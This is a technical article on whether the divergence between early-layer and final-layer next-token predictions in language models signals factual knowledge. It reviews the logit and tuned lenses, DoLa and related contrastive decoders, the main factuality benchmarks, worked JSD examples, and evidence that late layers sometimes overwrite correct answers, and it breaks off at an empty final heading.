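# Divergence between early-layer and final-layer predictions as a factuality signal in language models

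## How a layer's prediction is read out and compared with the final one

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, normally choosing each piece from the prediction of the last in a stack of processing layers. Researchers can also extract predictions from earlier layers, and these often disagree with the final one. Since 2023, some researchers have treated a large disagreement as a sign that the model is drawing on factual knowledge. They have also built decoders that use the disagreement to pick the next piece of text, in the hope of making the output more truthful. Whether this is justified depends on whether a large disagreement separates correct words from invented ones, and on how much the answer changes with the earlier layer used for comparison.

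### From tokens to a prediction at any layer

The pieces are tokens: short strings of characters, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rare one. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers, and passes it through its layers in order. Each layer has two main sublayers. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

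$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$, usually called the hidden state, and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer computes. The running total is called the residual stream.

After the final layer, the output head rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Standard decoding picks or samples the next token from this final distribution and doesn't use predictions from earlier layers.

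Since every layer adds to the same running total, the vector halfway up has the same length as the vector at the top, and the output head will accept it. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 and found that the distributions moved more or less steadily towards the final answer as the layers went by. The method became known as the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give a compact account of what it does. The final logits are a function of the current hidden state plus all the updates still to come, and the logit lens sets those remaining updates to zero:

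$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

LayerNorm rescales the layer's hidden state before the model converts it to logits. A softmax over these logits gives the early readout, the next-token distribution the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) subtract an early layer's prediction from the final layer's during decoding. They write $q_j$ for the prediction read out at layer $j$ and $q_N$ for the one at the final layer. Layer 0 is the word embedding, the vector before any layer has processed it. They call the final layer "mature" and the early layer they compare it with "premature". A more neutral name for the early layer is the contrast layer. The candidate set is the range of early layers from which a method may pick the contrast layer.

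### How far to trust an early readout

The output head is trained to read only final-layer vectors, so applying it to intermediate vectors depends on the layers sharing roughly the same coordinate system. This holds poorly in some models. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens failed to elicit plausible predictions from GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and the OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token itself rather than a plausible continuation.

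Readouts that look sensible can still be biased. For each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the same team averaged the readouts over a large body of text and compared the average with that of the final layer. An unbiased lens would give each vocabulary item the same average probability as the final layer does. The logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. In comparison, the final layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

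Their remedy is the tuned lens. For each layer they train a small correction, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, and apply it before the output head:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training leaves the language model frozen and adjusts only the correction, to bring the readout as close as possible to the final layer's distribution. It doesn't use correct answers, so the correction is unlikely to learn facts of its own. The tuned lens was far less biased than the logit lens, and it predicted the next token better at every depth of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) applied the tuned lens to three models that take images as well as text, and described readouts as typically moving from diffuse early predictions to sharp final ones.

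The choice of lens matters for a factuality signal. A logit-lens readout may differ from the final layer's prediction because the upper layers added a fact, or because the output head decoded an intermediate vector inaccurately. The tuned lens removes much of the decoding error, but it is trained to minimise the gap the signal is supposed to measure, so distances under the two lenses are not comparable. Chuang and colleagues apply the output head without a learned correction. They argue that residual connections make the hidden states evolve gradually, and that earlier work found such early exits effective without special training.

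Layers can also disagree for reasons unrelated to truth or to a faulty lens. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, used the logit lens on models transliterating words between scripts. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi, fragments of the word in Latin letters appeared in the readouts from about layer 20, before the Devanagari characters replaced them. The team did not compute a divergence, but such readouts would lie far from the final distribution even though they represent the same word.

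### Measuring the distance

The usual starting point for comparing two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $P$ puts probability on tokens that $Q$ considers unlikely. As a distance it has two awkward properties. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result, and the value has no upper limit. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) repairs both by measuring each distribution against their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

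$$JSD(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Because $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, neither can be more than twice $M$ on any token. The JSD therefore never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.693, and reaches it only when no token has nonzero probability under both distributions. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms; with base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1 bit.

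Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Washington State. The right answer is Olympia, and Seattle is a tempting wrong one. Chuang and colleagues use these two cities to illustrate their idea. In their example, Seattle is probable at every layer, while Olympia becomes more probable only in the higher layers. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, and the rest of the vocabulary is pooled into a third entry.

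| Token | Early readout | Final layer | Average | Contribution to JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0023 |
| Olympia | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.0482 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.0262 |

The KL divergence from the early readout to the average is 0.082, and from the final layer to the average it is 0.071. Averaging the two gives a JSD of 0.077 nats, about a ninth of the maximum. The plain KL divergence between the two layers would be 0.300 in one direction and 0.353 in the other. Olympia contributes about 63% of the JSD and Seattle almost nothing. Seattle is still the most probable token at the final layer, so a decoder that always takes the most probable token would get the answer wrong, even though the divergence mostly reflects Olympia's rise in probability.

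"Divergence across layers" can refer to any of three quantities, and results for one do not carry over to the others.

- **Early against final**, $JSD(q_N\,\|\,q_j)$. This is the quantity in the example and in DoLa. It captures the net change over all the layers above $j$.
- **Adjacent layers**, $JSD(q_{j+1}\,\|\,q_j)$. This captures what one layer changed, whether or not later layers undo it.
- **Before against after one sublayer**, for instance the readout just before and just after a layer's feed-forward network. This narrows the change to one component, which is useful to anyone who suspects that feed-forward networks hold the facts.

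The JSDs between adjacent layers only loosely constrain the JSD between an early layer and the final one. The square root of the JSD obeys the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do, so if five adjacent steps each have a JSD of 0.01, the early-to-final JSD is at most (5 × 0.1)² = 0.25. It can also be zero, if the later steps cancel the earlier ones.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on layer-contrastive decoding (choosing tokens from the difference between layers) comes from four sets of questions. The most frequently used is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions in 38 categories. The questions were written to provoke imitative falsehoods, false statements that people write often enough for a model to learn them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

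In the main version of TruthfulQA, the model writes a free answer, and a judge decides whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" always passes. Later papers therefore report a combined score, Truth\*Info, for answers that are both truthful and informative. This score is not the product of the two percentages. For plain LLaMA-33B, Chuang and colleagues report 62.5% truthful, 69.0% informative and a combined score of 31.7%, while the product would be 43.1%. The figures fit a score computed answer by answer, with many of the truthful answers being uninformative. The judge is usually another language model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 that agreed with human verdicts on truthfulness in 90 to 96% of cases for models it had not seen, which is good but leaves room for doubt about gains of a point or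 two.

In the multiple-choice version, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each reference answer, true or false, and scores the ranking. The model generates no text, so no judge is needed. There are three scores, MC1, MC2 and MC3, and the definitions of MC2 and MC3 vary between papers. For one question, the probabilities, normalised to sum to one, might be 0.40 for the best true answer, 0.15 for a second true answer, and 0.25 and 0.20 for two false ones.

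| Score | Definition | Result on the example |
|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 1 if the best true answer is the most probable | 1 |
| MC2, as a total | Total probability of the true answers | 0.55 |
| MC2, as a threshold | 1 if the true answers outweigh the false ones | 1 |
| MC3, averaged | Share of true answers that outrank every false one | 0.5 |
| MC3, strict | 1 if all true answers outrank all false ones | 0 |

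Lin and colleagues proposed the total as the score, and *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines MC2 that way. *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) gives the threshold definition of MC2 and the averaged form of MC3. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) also gives the threshold definition of MC2, but uses the strict form of MC3. Written definitions may not match the code that produced the numbers, so MC2 and MC3 scores are safest to compare within one paper. Only MC1 has an agreed definition, but Chuang and colleagues warn that its winner-takes-all rule makes it more sensitive to fluctuations.

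When a model sees all the options for a TruthfulQA question at once and has to pick one, it can do well by avoiding wrong options that paraphrase each other. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, acknowledges this flaw and recommends a version with one right and one wrong option, though models scored much the same on both versions. The flaw hardly affects evaluations that score each answer separately, as MC1 originally did.

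FACTOR, from *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023), tests longer text. Each item pairs a passage from a corpus with its true next sentence and three false variants, which a language model wrote by making minimal edits, such as changing 1985 to 1987. A model gets the item right if it gives the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token. There are 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news and 236 from expert answers. The four sentences share most of their tokens, so the few that carry the fact have to shift an average over the whole sentence. A decoder that distorts the probabilities of ordinary words can therefore score worse even if it improves those of names and dates.

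The remaining two test reasoning. StrategyQA, from Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, has 2,780 yes/no questions whose steps the model must work out for itself. To answer the one in the title, it has to compare Aristotle's dates with the invention of the laptop. GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each taking two to eight steps. Scoring checks only the final answer, and Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right one by faulty reasoning.

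### Needing a fact and getting it wrong

All four benchmarks grade whole answers, so a better score shows that a decoder improved the answers, but not that the divergence identifies the false tokens. Testing that directly requires labeling each token as correct or fabricated, where a fabricated token is one that makes a factual claim false according to some reference. The standard summary of such a test is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random fabricated token has a higher divergence than a random correct one. For example, if two fabricated tokens have divergences of 0.30 and 0.05, and three correct ones have 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02, the fabricated token has the higher value in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means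 that fabricated tokens tend to have lower divergences than correct ones.

Chuang and colleagues originally argued that the divergence stays large when the model is about to write a name or a date, which takes knowledge, and fades early for words like "the" or "was". Their claim concerns the kind of token that comes next, so the divergence can also stay large when a model gives the wrong year for a Nobel Prize. In the three-token example, replacing Olympia with Tacoma, a false answer, without changing the probabilities leaves the JSD at 0.077, because the JSD depends only on the probabilities.

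The two claims are easy to confuse in the data because fabricated tokens are mostly entity tokens (parts of names, dates and places), while most correct tokens are ordinary words. Suppose a text has 80 ordinary words and 20 entity tokens, of which 5 are fabricated. If divergence is higher on every entity token than on any ordinary word, but random with respect to truth among the entity tokens, each fabricated token outranks all 80 ordinary words and, on average, half of the 15 correct entity tokens. The expected AUROC is then 87.5/95, or about 0.92, even though divergence does not distinguish correct entity tokens from fabricated ones. The expected AUROC on the entity tokens alone is 0.5.

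## Observations of where the divergence is large, token by token

The idea that divergence marks factual knowledge began with an analysis of a single answer. Chuang and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize and in which year. It correctly answered Wole Soyinka, in 1986. For each token of the answer, they computed the JSD between the final layer's prediction and the early readout at every even-numbered layer, starting from layer 0. They arranged the results in a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, so each column shows how deep into the model the prediction keeps changing.

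The JSD was still extremely high in the upper layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986". It became very small from the middle layers onwards for "was", "the", "to" and "in", and for phrases that the answer repeats from the question, such as "first Nigerian" and "Nobel Prize". Chuang and colleagues took the late changes as a sign that the upper layers may be adding factual knowledge, and the early convergence as a sign that the model had already decided on an easy token by the middle layers. This motivated DoLa's subtraction.

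The pattern in the map has other possible explanations. "Soyinka" carries a fact, but it is also a rare word that doesn't appear in the question, and many other names could grammatically replace it. "The" is common and easy to predict. "Nobel" is part of a name but still settles early, presumably because the question contains it, so being part of a name is not enough to keep the divergence high. One answer isn't enough to separate the effects of these properties. Because the answer is correct, the map also doesn't show the divergence for a wrong name or year.

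### A count over news text

Chuang and colleagues followed the map with one quantitative check, in an appendix. They ran LLaMA-7B on the validation set of CoNLL-2003, about 3,250 examples of news text in which annotators had marked the names. They used teacher forcing, so the model predicted each token from the human text before it, not from its own earlier predictions. For each position they found the critical layer, their term for the even-numbered layer whose readout had the largest JSD from the final layer. They then split the positions by whether the next token in the text belonged to a name.

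The two middle rows below add up their figures for individual layers.

| Critical layer | Entity tokens | Non-entity tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embedding) | 35.56% | 75.55% |
| 2 to 20 | 6.82% | 2.84% |
| 22 to 28 | 32.21% | 8.66% |
| 30 | 25.40% | 12.98% |

The divergence almost always peaks at the very bottom of the model or near the top. At layer 0 no attention has taken place, so the vector contains only the last input token, and the readout is the same every time that token occurs. The final prediction uses the whole context and will usually be far from this readout. We would therefore expect a critical layer of 0 for any token whose readouts move steadily towards the final prediction.

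A maximum at layer 30 is much stranger, because it means that the readout two layers from the end is further from the final prediction than the readout of the bare embedding. The last two layers must therefore have changed the prediction sharply. This happened for a quarter of the entity tokens and about an eighth of the others, which is the paper's best evidence that late changes are more common on names.

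The table shows which layer has the largest divergence, but not how large it is. A token with a JSD of 0.60 at layer 0 and 0.59 at layer 30 would count towards layer 0, even though its prediction still changes a great deal after layer 30. The Soyinka map suggested that the divergence on ordinary words is small by the middle layers, but the 75.55% figure does not confirm this.

The separation is also moderate. A test that labeled every token with a critical layer of 22 or higher as part of a name would catch 57.6% of the entity tokens and wrongly flag 21.6% of the rest, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.68. Ordinary tokens are far more numerous in most text. If there were five of them for every entity token, about 65% of the flagged tokens would not be part of a name.

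Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this overlap is noise, because the divergence is computed from the model's predictions while the labels describe the words the journalist wrote. If a sentence begins "The minister flew to" and the model favours "Paris" while the text continues with "a", the position counts as non-entity even though the model was about to produce a place name. The opposite mismatch also occurs. They note that labelling the model's own output by hand would be more accurate, but expensive. The annotation scheme probably adds to the noise. CoNLL-2003 marks only people, places, organisations and miscellaneous names, so a bare year such as 1986 counts as a non-entity token, although years were one of the two cases that stood out in the map. These errors tend to make the two columns more similar, so the true gap may be wider than the table suggests.

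Better labels of this kind would still not show whether divergence is related to factual accuracy. The sentences are human-written news, the annotators marked names rather than errors, and no one checked the model's predictions against the facts.

### Which layer is closest to the true next token

Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, tested whether the final layer's prediction is closer to the truth than those of earlier layers. Their decoder, which combines the differences from all layers, relies on this assumption. They read out the next-token prediction at every layer of three LLaMA-2 base models on 200 true claims from FACTOR, and measured the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and what they call the real-world distribution. The final layer's prediction was closer to that distribution than any early layer's.

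The result is easier to interpret with a simplification that Zhang and colleagues make when they derive their method, namely that the real-world distribution puts all its probability on the token $x$ that should come next. The KL divergence then reduces to

$$KL(P_{\text{real}}\,\|\,q_j) = -\ln q_j(x)$$

where $q_j(x)$ is the probability that layer $j$ gives to that token. In the Washington example, the early readout gives Olympia a probability of 0.1 and the final layer gives it 0.4, so the divergence falls from 2.30 to 0.92. On this reading, the check found that the final layer generally gives the true continuation more probability than the earlier layers do. Training minimises this same quantity at the final layer and at no other, so the opposite result would have been remarkable. Zhang and colleagues make the connection themselves and use it to argue that the direction from an early layer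 to the final one points roughly towards the truth.

That result holds for true text, averaged over tokens. Most of the tokens in a FACTOR claim are ordinary words, so the average can improve with depth because the final layer is better at grammar and common phrases. Zhang and colleagues did not test FACTOR's false variants this way. The final layer would probably do better on those too, since they share most of their words with the true sentences, and then the comparison would not distinguish true sentences from false ones.

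Neither paper's layer-by-layer observations include a token labelled as fabricated, so they can't show whether the divergence differs between correct and invented names.

### Names and ordinary words in later models

The closest checks on newer models mostly measure when the eventual token reaches the top of the readout, rather than the JSD. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, using the tuned lens on GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave each model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, let it predict the next word, and classified that word by part of speech. Since they labeled the model's own prediction, their analysis avoids the mismatch in the CoNLL count.

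In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, a determiner such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top prediction was almost twice as likely to match the final layer's when that layer predicted a function word or punctuation mark as when it predicted a content word.

However, the late group contains verbs and adjectives as well as names. Most verbs don't state a checkable fact, so a late change can't by itself mean that the model is recalling one. Gupta and colleagues also found that tokens within a single answer reach the top rank at different depths. They used factual questions from MQuAKE and, for the main analysis, kept only those the model answered correctly. The first token of a multi-token answer reached the top rank at around layer 25 in both models. In Pythia-6.9B,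 the tokens of a three-token answer reached it at about layers 27, 20 and 12. Later tokens also reached it at earlier layers than the first when the answer was wrong. Once a model has produced the start of a name, the rest is often easy to predict. This may partly explain why more than a third of the entity tokens in the CoNLL count had their maximum at layer 0, since that count treats every piece of a name alike.

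Word frequency explains some of the difference between function words and content words. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third at the final layer. About 80% of those early predictions later changed. "The" therefore reaches the top early partly because early readouts rank common words first almost everywhere, whether or not they fit. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because function words still came before content words when Gupta and colleagues counted the last time a token entered the top ranks instead of the first.

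### The early rows and the lens

These frequency results depend on the tuned lens, whereas DoLa's map uses the logit lens. When Gupta and colleagues applied the logit lens to the same models, tokens outside the thousand most frequent instead dominated the early layers' top predictions, and common words received far less probability in the early layers than in the final layer. They attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early vectors properly.

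If the same holds for LLaMA-7B, it would account for much of the peak at layer 0. When the final layer gives "the" a high probability and the early readout gives it almost none, the decoding failure alone makes the JSD large. Chuang and colleagues found a related problem in MPT-7B, which uses the same weights for its word embedding and its output head. Reading out layer 0 in that model nearly returns the input token, so they excluded that layer.

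*PruneCD* (2025), which proposes another way to build the early prediction, measured the entropy of DoLa's early readouts, or how widely they spread probability across tokens. The average was 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. If the unit is nats and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, as Llama 3's does, a uniform distribution would have an entropy of 11.76. A readout this close to uniform contains almost no information about the next token, so its divergence from the final layer mostly measures how confident the final layer is.

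### Late changes on tokens that are not names

DoLa's account also depends on predictions for ordinary words settling early, and in several recent models many of them seem not to. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, applied the logit lens to text generated by six open models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B. For each token, Hu recorded the settling layer, the earliest layer from which the top prediction stays the same through the final layer. The share of tokens that settled only in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models.

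Hu did not separate names from other tokens, but names are very unlikely to make up 85% of a text. The top predictions for many function words and punctuation marks must therefore still be changing in the last six of gpt-oss-20B's 24 layers. I would not put too much weight on the exact percentages, because the models worked from only nine prompts and often repeated themselves. One 2,048-token run of Llama-3.1-8B contained only 45 distinct tokens. The JSD can also be small when the top prediction changes, for example when two nearly equal candidates swap places.

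Early settling is also in doubt for copied words, the other group that showed it in the Soyinka map. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) describes experiments in which only a limited window of layers could attend to an entity in the prompt. The model extracted the entity in the second half of its layers, and a group around layer 20 was critical. If a name reaches the prediction position only at that depth, the readout is unlikely to have settled on it by the middle layers. The early layers still had to attend to the same position for the copying to work, so they contribute something a readout may not show.

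Results for models that take images as well as text are similar. *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the JSD between adjacent layers, not between each layer and the final one. This JSD was large in the shallow layers and dropped to near zero after about layer 18. The paper singles out some words for their behaviour in the deep layers, including "boy" and "standing", which are informative but are not names or dates.

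*Steering off Course* (2025), which re-tests DoLa on other models, found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers are both low in the early layers and begin to rise steeply at the same layer. This is the observation hardest to reconcile with DoLa's account. In the Washington example, subtracting an early readout helps because only Olympia's probability rises late. If the correct and incorrect answers rise together, the early readout gives little information about which one is right.

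## What the mathematics of the measure allows a large divergence to mean

Token maps show where a final prediction is far from an early one, but not why. Chuang and colleagues propose that factual knowledge appears in the upper layers. Alternatively, late layers may overwrite a correct answer that the model had already reached, or the early readout may contain almost no information, in which case any confident final prediction would be far from it.

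The three readings lead to different predictions. If the late layers add knowledge, the right answer gains probability between the contrast layer and the final layer, and subtracting the early readout helps. Names with a large divergence should then be correct more often than other names, because a model that lacks the fact has nothing to add in those layers. If the late layers overwrite correct answers, the model should do better when stopped early, and the divergence should be larger on the wrong names. Subtraction would then do harm, because it favors tokens that gained probability late, which in this case are the wrong ones. If the early readout is uninformative, the divergence should be close to its maximum on almost every token, and subtraction should change very little.

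### One value for opposite histories

In the Washington example, replacing Olympia with a false answer, swapping the two city names, or exchanging the two layers leaves the JSD at 0.077.

| Case | Seattle, early to final | Olympia, early to final | JSD | Likelier city at the final layer | City favoured by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.077 | Seattle | Olympia |
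| City names swapped | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.5 | 0.077 | Olympia | Seattle |
| Layers exchanged | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.077 | Seattle | Seattle |

In the original case, the true answer gains probability in the later layers, so subtracting the early-layer prediction corrects the model. If the names are swapped, the false answer gains probability instead, and the same subtraction turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the early and final layers are exchanged, the upper layers cut the probability of the true answer to a quarter.

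For any two distributions, relabelling the vocabulary in the same way for both layers leaves the divergence unchanged, because it only reorders the terms of the sum. Swapping the two layers also leaves it unchanged, because the formula is symmetric. Any link between divergence and correctness must therefore come from how trained models happen to behave.

### Late layers that make the answer worse

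Overwriting does happen, at least under some conditions. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 language models classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or the topic of a news item. Each prompt contained up to 40 worked examples. In the main test, every example was mislabelled by a consistent scheme, such as swapping positive and negative. They applied the logit lens at each layer and measured how often the readout favoured the right label, after correcting for the model's general preference for some labels over others.

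Up to a certain layer, accuracy was about the same whether the examples in the prompt were right or wrong. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. With incorrect examples, switching off every layer after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average score over 14 datasets from 37.4% to 47.7%. With correct examples, it lowered the score from 65.5% to 64.0%, a difference of about one standard error.

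The effect was much smaller in the other two models tested this way. GPT2-XL gained 2.7 points from the cut and GPT-NeoX gained 0.9, with standard errors of about 1.5 points on each score. But in Llama2-7B, the readout at layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets, so the pattern isn't unique to GPT-J.

Halawi and colleagues traced most of the damage to attention. Switching off only GPT-J's late attention heads, the separate units of an attention sublayer, recovered almost the whole gain (47.6%), while switching off only its late feed-forward networks recovered almost none (38.0%). Some of the late heads attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five such heads narrowed the gap between correct and incorrect prompts by 38.9% on average.

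This result is narrower than it may sound, because the late layers were copying false text from the prompt, and someone who asks for the capital of Washington State normally supplies no false examples to copy. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite it for the claim that hidden states may contain the true answer even when the model hallucinates, which goes beyond classification with false examples. The experiment doesn't test whether late layers also displace a correct answer when a model invents a name unprompted, and it measured accuracy, not divergence. Still, the wrong label gains probability late in this setting, so subtracting a mid-depth readout would push the model further towards it.

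### An early readout that contains nothing

A flat readout, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, is the extreme case of an uninformative one. Suppose the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the final layer spreads its probability evenly over $k$ of them. Writing $a = k/V$, the JSD between the two is

$$JSD = \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1+a)\ln(1+a) - a \ln a\right]$$

The table applies this to a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of LLaMA-7B's.

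| Tokens sharing the final layer's probability | JSD from a flat readout |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.692 |
| 100 | 0.683 |
| 1,000 | 0.623 |
| 10,000 | 0.333 |

The divergence differs by only 0.010 between a final layer that puts all its probability on one token and one that splits it among a hundred. This small variation runs against DoLa's account, since the divergence is highest when the final layer is most certain. A function word required by grammar would score slightly higher than a name with dozens of plausible alternatives.

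By contrast, the Soyinka map shows very small divergences on "was" and "the" from the middle layers onwards. Flat readouts can't produce divergences that small when the final layer is confident, so LLaMA-7B's readouts for those tokens must have been close to its final prediction. Uninformative readouts therefore can't be the whole explanation for that model.

If the final layer is certain of one token, the same formula makes the JSD depend only on the probability $a$ that the early readout gives to that token. An early probability of 0.1 gives 0.526, and an early probability of 0.001 gives 0.689. The JSD is the same whether the rest of the early probability was all on Seattle, so that the late layers corrected a confident mistake, or was spread over the whole vocabulary. The early readout may also be in a different language from the final answer, much like the Latin-script readouts in the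 transliteration experiments. Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, found that DoLa does not work well on non-English tasks and attributed this to such a mismatch.

Subtracting a flat readout has no effect on the ranking of tokens. DoLa scores a token by the logarithm of its final probability minus the logarithm of its early one, and when the early probability is $1/V$ for every token, the score is

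$$\ln q_N(x) - \ln \frac{1}{V} = \ln q_N(x) + \ln V$$

If the early layer gives every token the same probability, contrasting it with the final layer adds the same constant to every token's score, 10.37 for a vocabulary of 32,000. The softmax cancels this constant, so the final-layer probabilities don't change, apart from any tokens that the plausibility filter removes because their final-layer probability is too low. In the Washington example, a flat early prediction raises the JSD from 0.077 to 0.693, the largest possible value, but the contrast still leaves Seattle ahead of Olympia.

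DoLa picks as its contrast layer the candidate whose readout has the largest JSD from the final layer. Chuang and colleagues want that readout to be "plausible but less factual", but the rule will tend to select a flat one instead. A readout that favours a tempting wrong answer usually shares some probability with the final prediction, which lowers its JSD, while a flat readout shares almost none.

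### How flat the readouts are

*PruneCD* reports a mean entropy of 11.75 for DoLa's early readouts, measured with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. These readouts are almost uniform only if the entropy is in nats, and the paper's entropy formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm.

If the unit is nats, the readouts' mean entropy of 11.75 is 0.012 below the maximum for the model's 128,256 tokens and equivalent to an even spread over about 126,700 of them. If the unit is bits, the maximum is 16.97, and 11.75 is equivalent to an even spread over about 3,400 tokens, which is diffuse but far from uniform. The unit must be nats, because *PruneCD* also describes the early probabilities as collapsing to about 10⁻⁵ per token, and a uniform distribution over this vocabulary gives 0.8 × 10⁻⁵. The full model's mean entropy of 1.37 is equivalent to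 an even choice among about four tokens.

The early readouts carried some signal. Their 25 most probable tokens shared 0.43 tokens on average with the final layer's top 25, while two random sets of 25 would share about 0.005. *PruneCD* replaces the early readout with a version of the model that skips several layers, for which the overlap was 15.50 and the entropy was 2.27.

Even a nearly flat early readout can change which token ranks first when the final probabilities are close. If one token's early logit is 0.3 higher than another's, subtraction can reverse their order only when the first token's final probability is less than 1.35 times the second's. Seattle's probability is 1.25 times Olympia's, so an early gap of 0.3 in Seattle's favor would be enough to reverse them. In the example that *PruneCD* plots, even the highest early logits were below 0.3.

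A software detail may explain much of the flatness. *PruneCD* used Hugging Face's implementation of DoLa for its generation tasks. That code multiplies each early hidden state directly by the unembedding matrix, without the rescaling that the model applies before the same multiplication at the final layer. Halawi and colleagues include this rescaling in their logit lens.

If the raw vector is much smaller than a rescaled one, its logits are proportionally smaller. Dividing the logits 2, 1 and 0 by ten, for example, changes their probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which keeps their order but makes them nearly equal. *PruneCD* doesn't test this explanation and proposes that an early exit misses a sharpening stage in the upper layers. The two explanations are compatible, and only a rerun with the rescaling restored would show how much each contributes.

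A layer with a flat readout can still hold far more information than the output head extracts from it. When Fedzechkina and colleagues asked models a yes/no question about one object in an image, simple classifiers trained on the hidden states recovered most properties of the scene almost perfectly, including ones not mentioned in the question.

### What a tuned lens would change

The tuned lens should remove most of the flatness, because its training penalises readouts far from the final prediction. When a hidden state holds no information about the context, the lens gets closer to the final prediction on average by outputting general word frequencies than by treating all tokens as equally likely. An ideal lens would output the average of all the final predictions that follow from the same hidden state. The remaining divergence would then reflect what the later layers add beyond what that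 hidden state already implies.

If the early readout is close to word frequency, subtracting its log-probabilities from the final layer's can change which word ranks first, though not necessarily in favour of the truth. Suppose the final layer gives "the" a probability of 0.5 and "Olympia" 0.2, while the early readout gives them 0.05 and 0.00001. The final probability is 10 times the early one for "the" and 20,000 times for "Olympia", so the subtraction ranks "Olympia" first. An equally rare but wrong name, such as "Tacoma", would rank above "the" by the same margin if it had the same final probability. The subtraction favours rare words over common ones, which helps only if the final layer wrongly ranked a common word above a name and that name is correct.

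A tuned lens would not distinguish late knowledge from overwriting, because both leave a gap between the early readout and the final layer. It could also hide some overwriting, because it is trained to match the final layer's distribution, including its mistakes. If the upper layers regularly replace a good answer with a bad one, a lens fitted to layer 16 may learn to output the bad one.

### How the code computes the divergence

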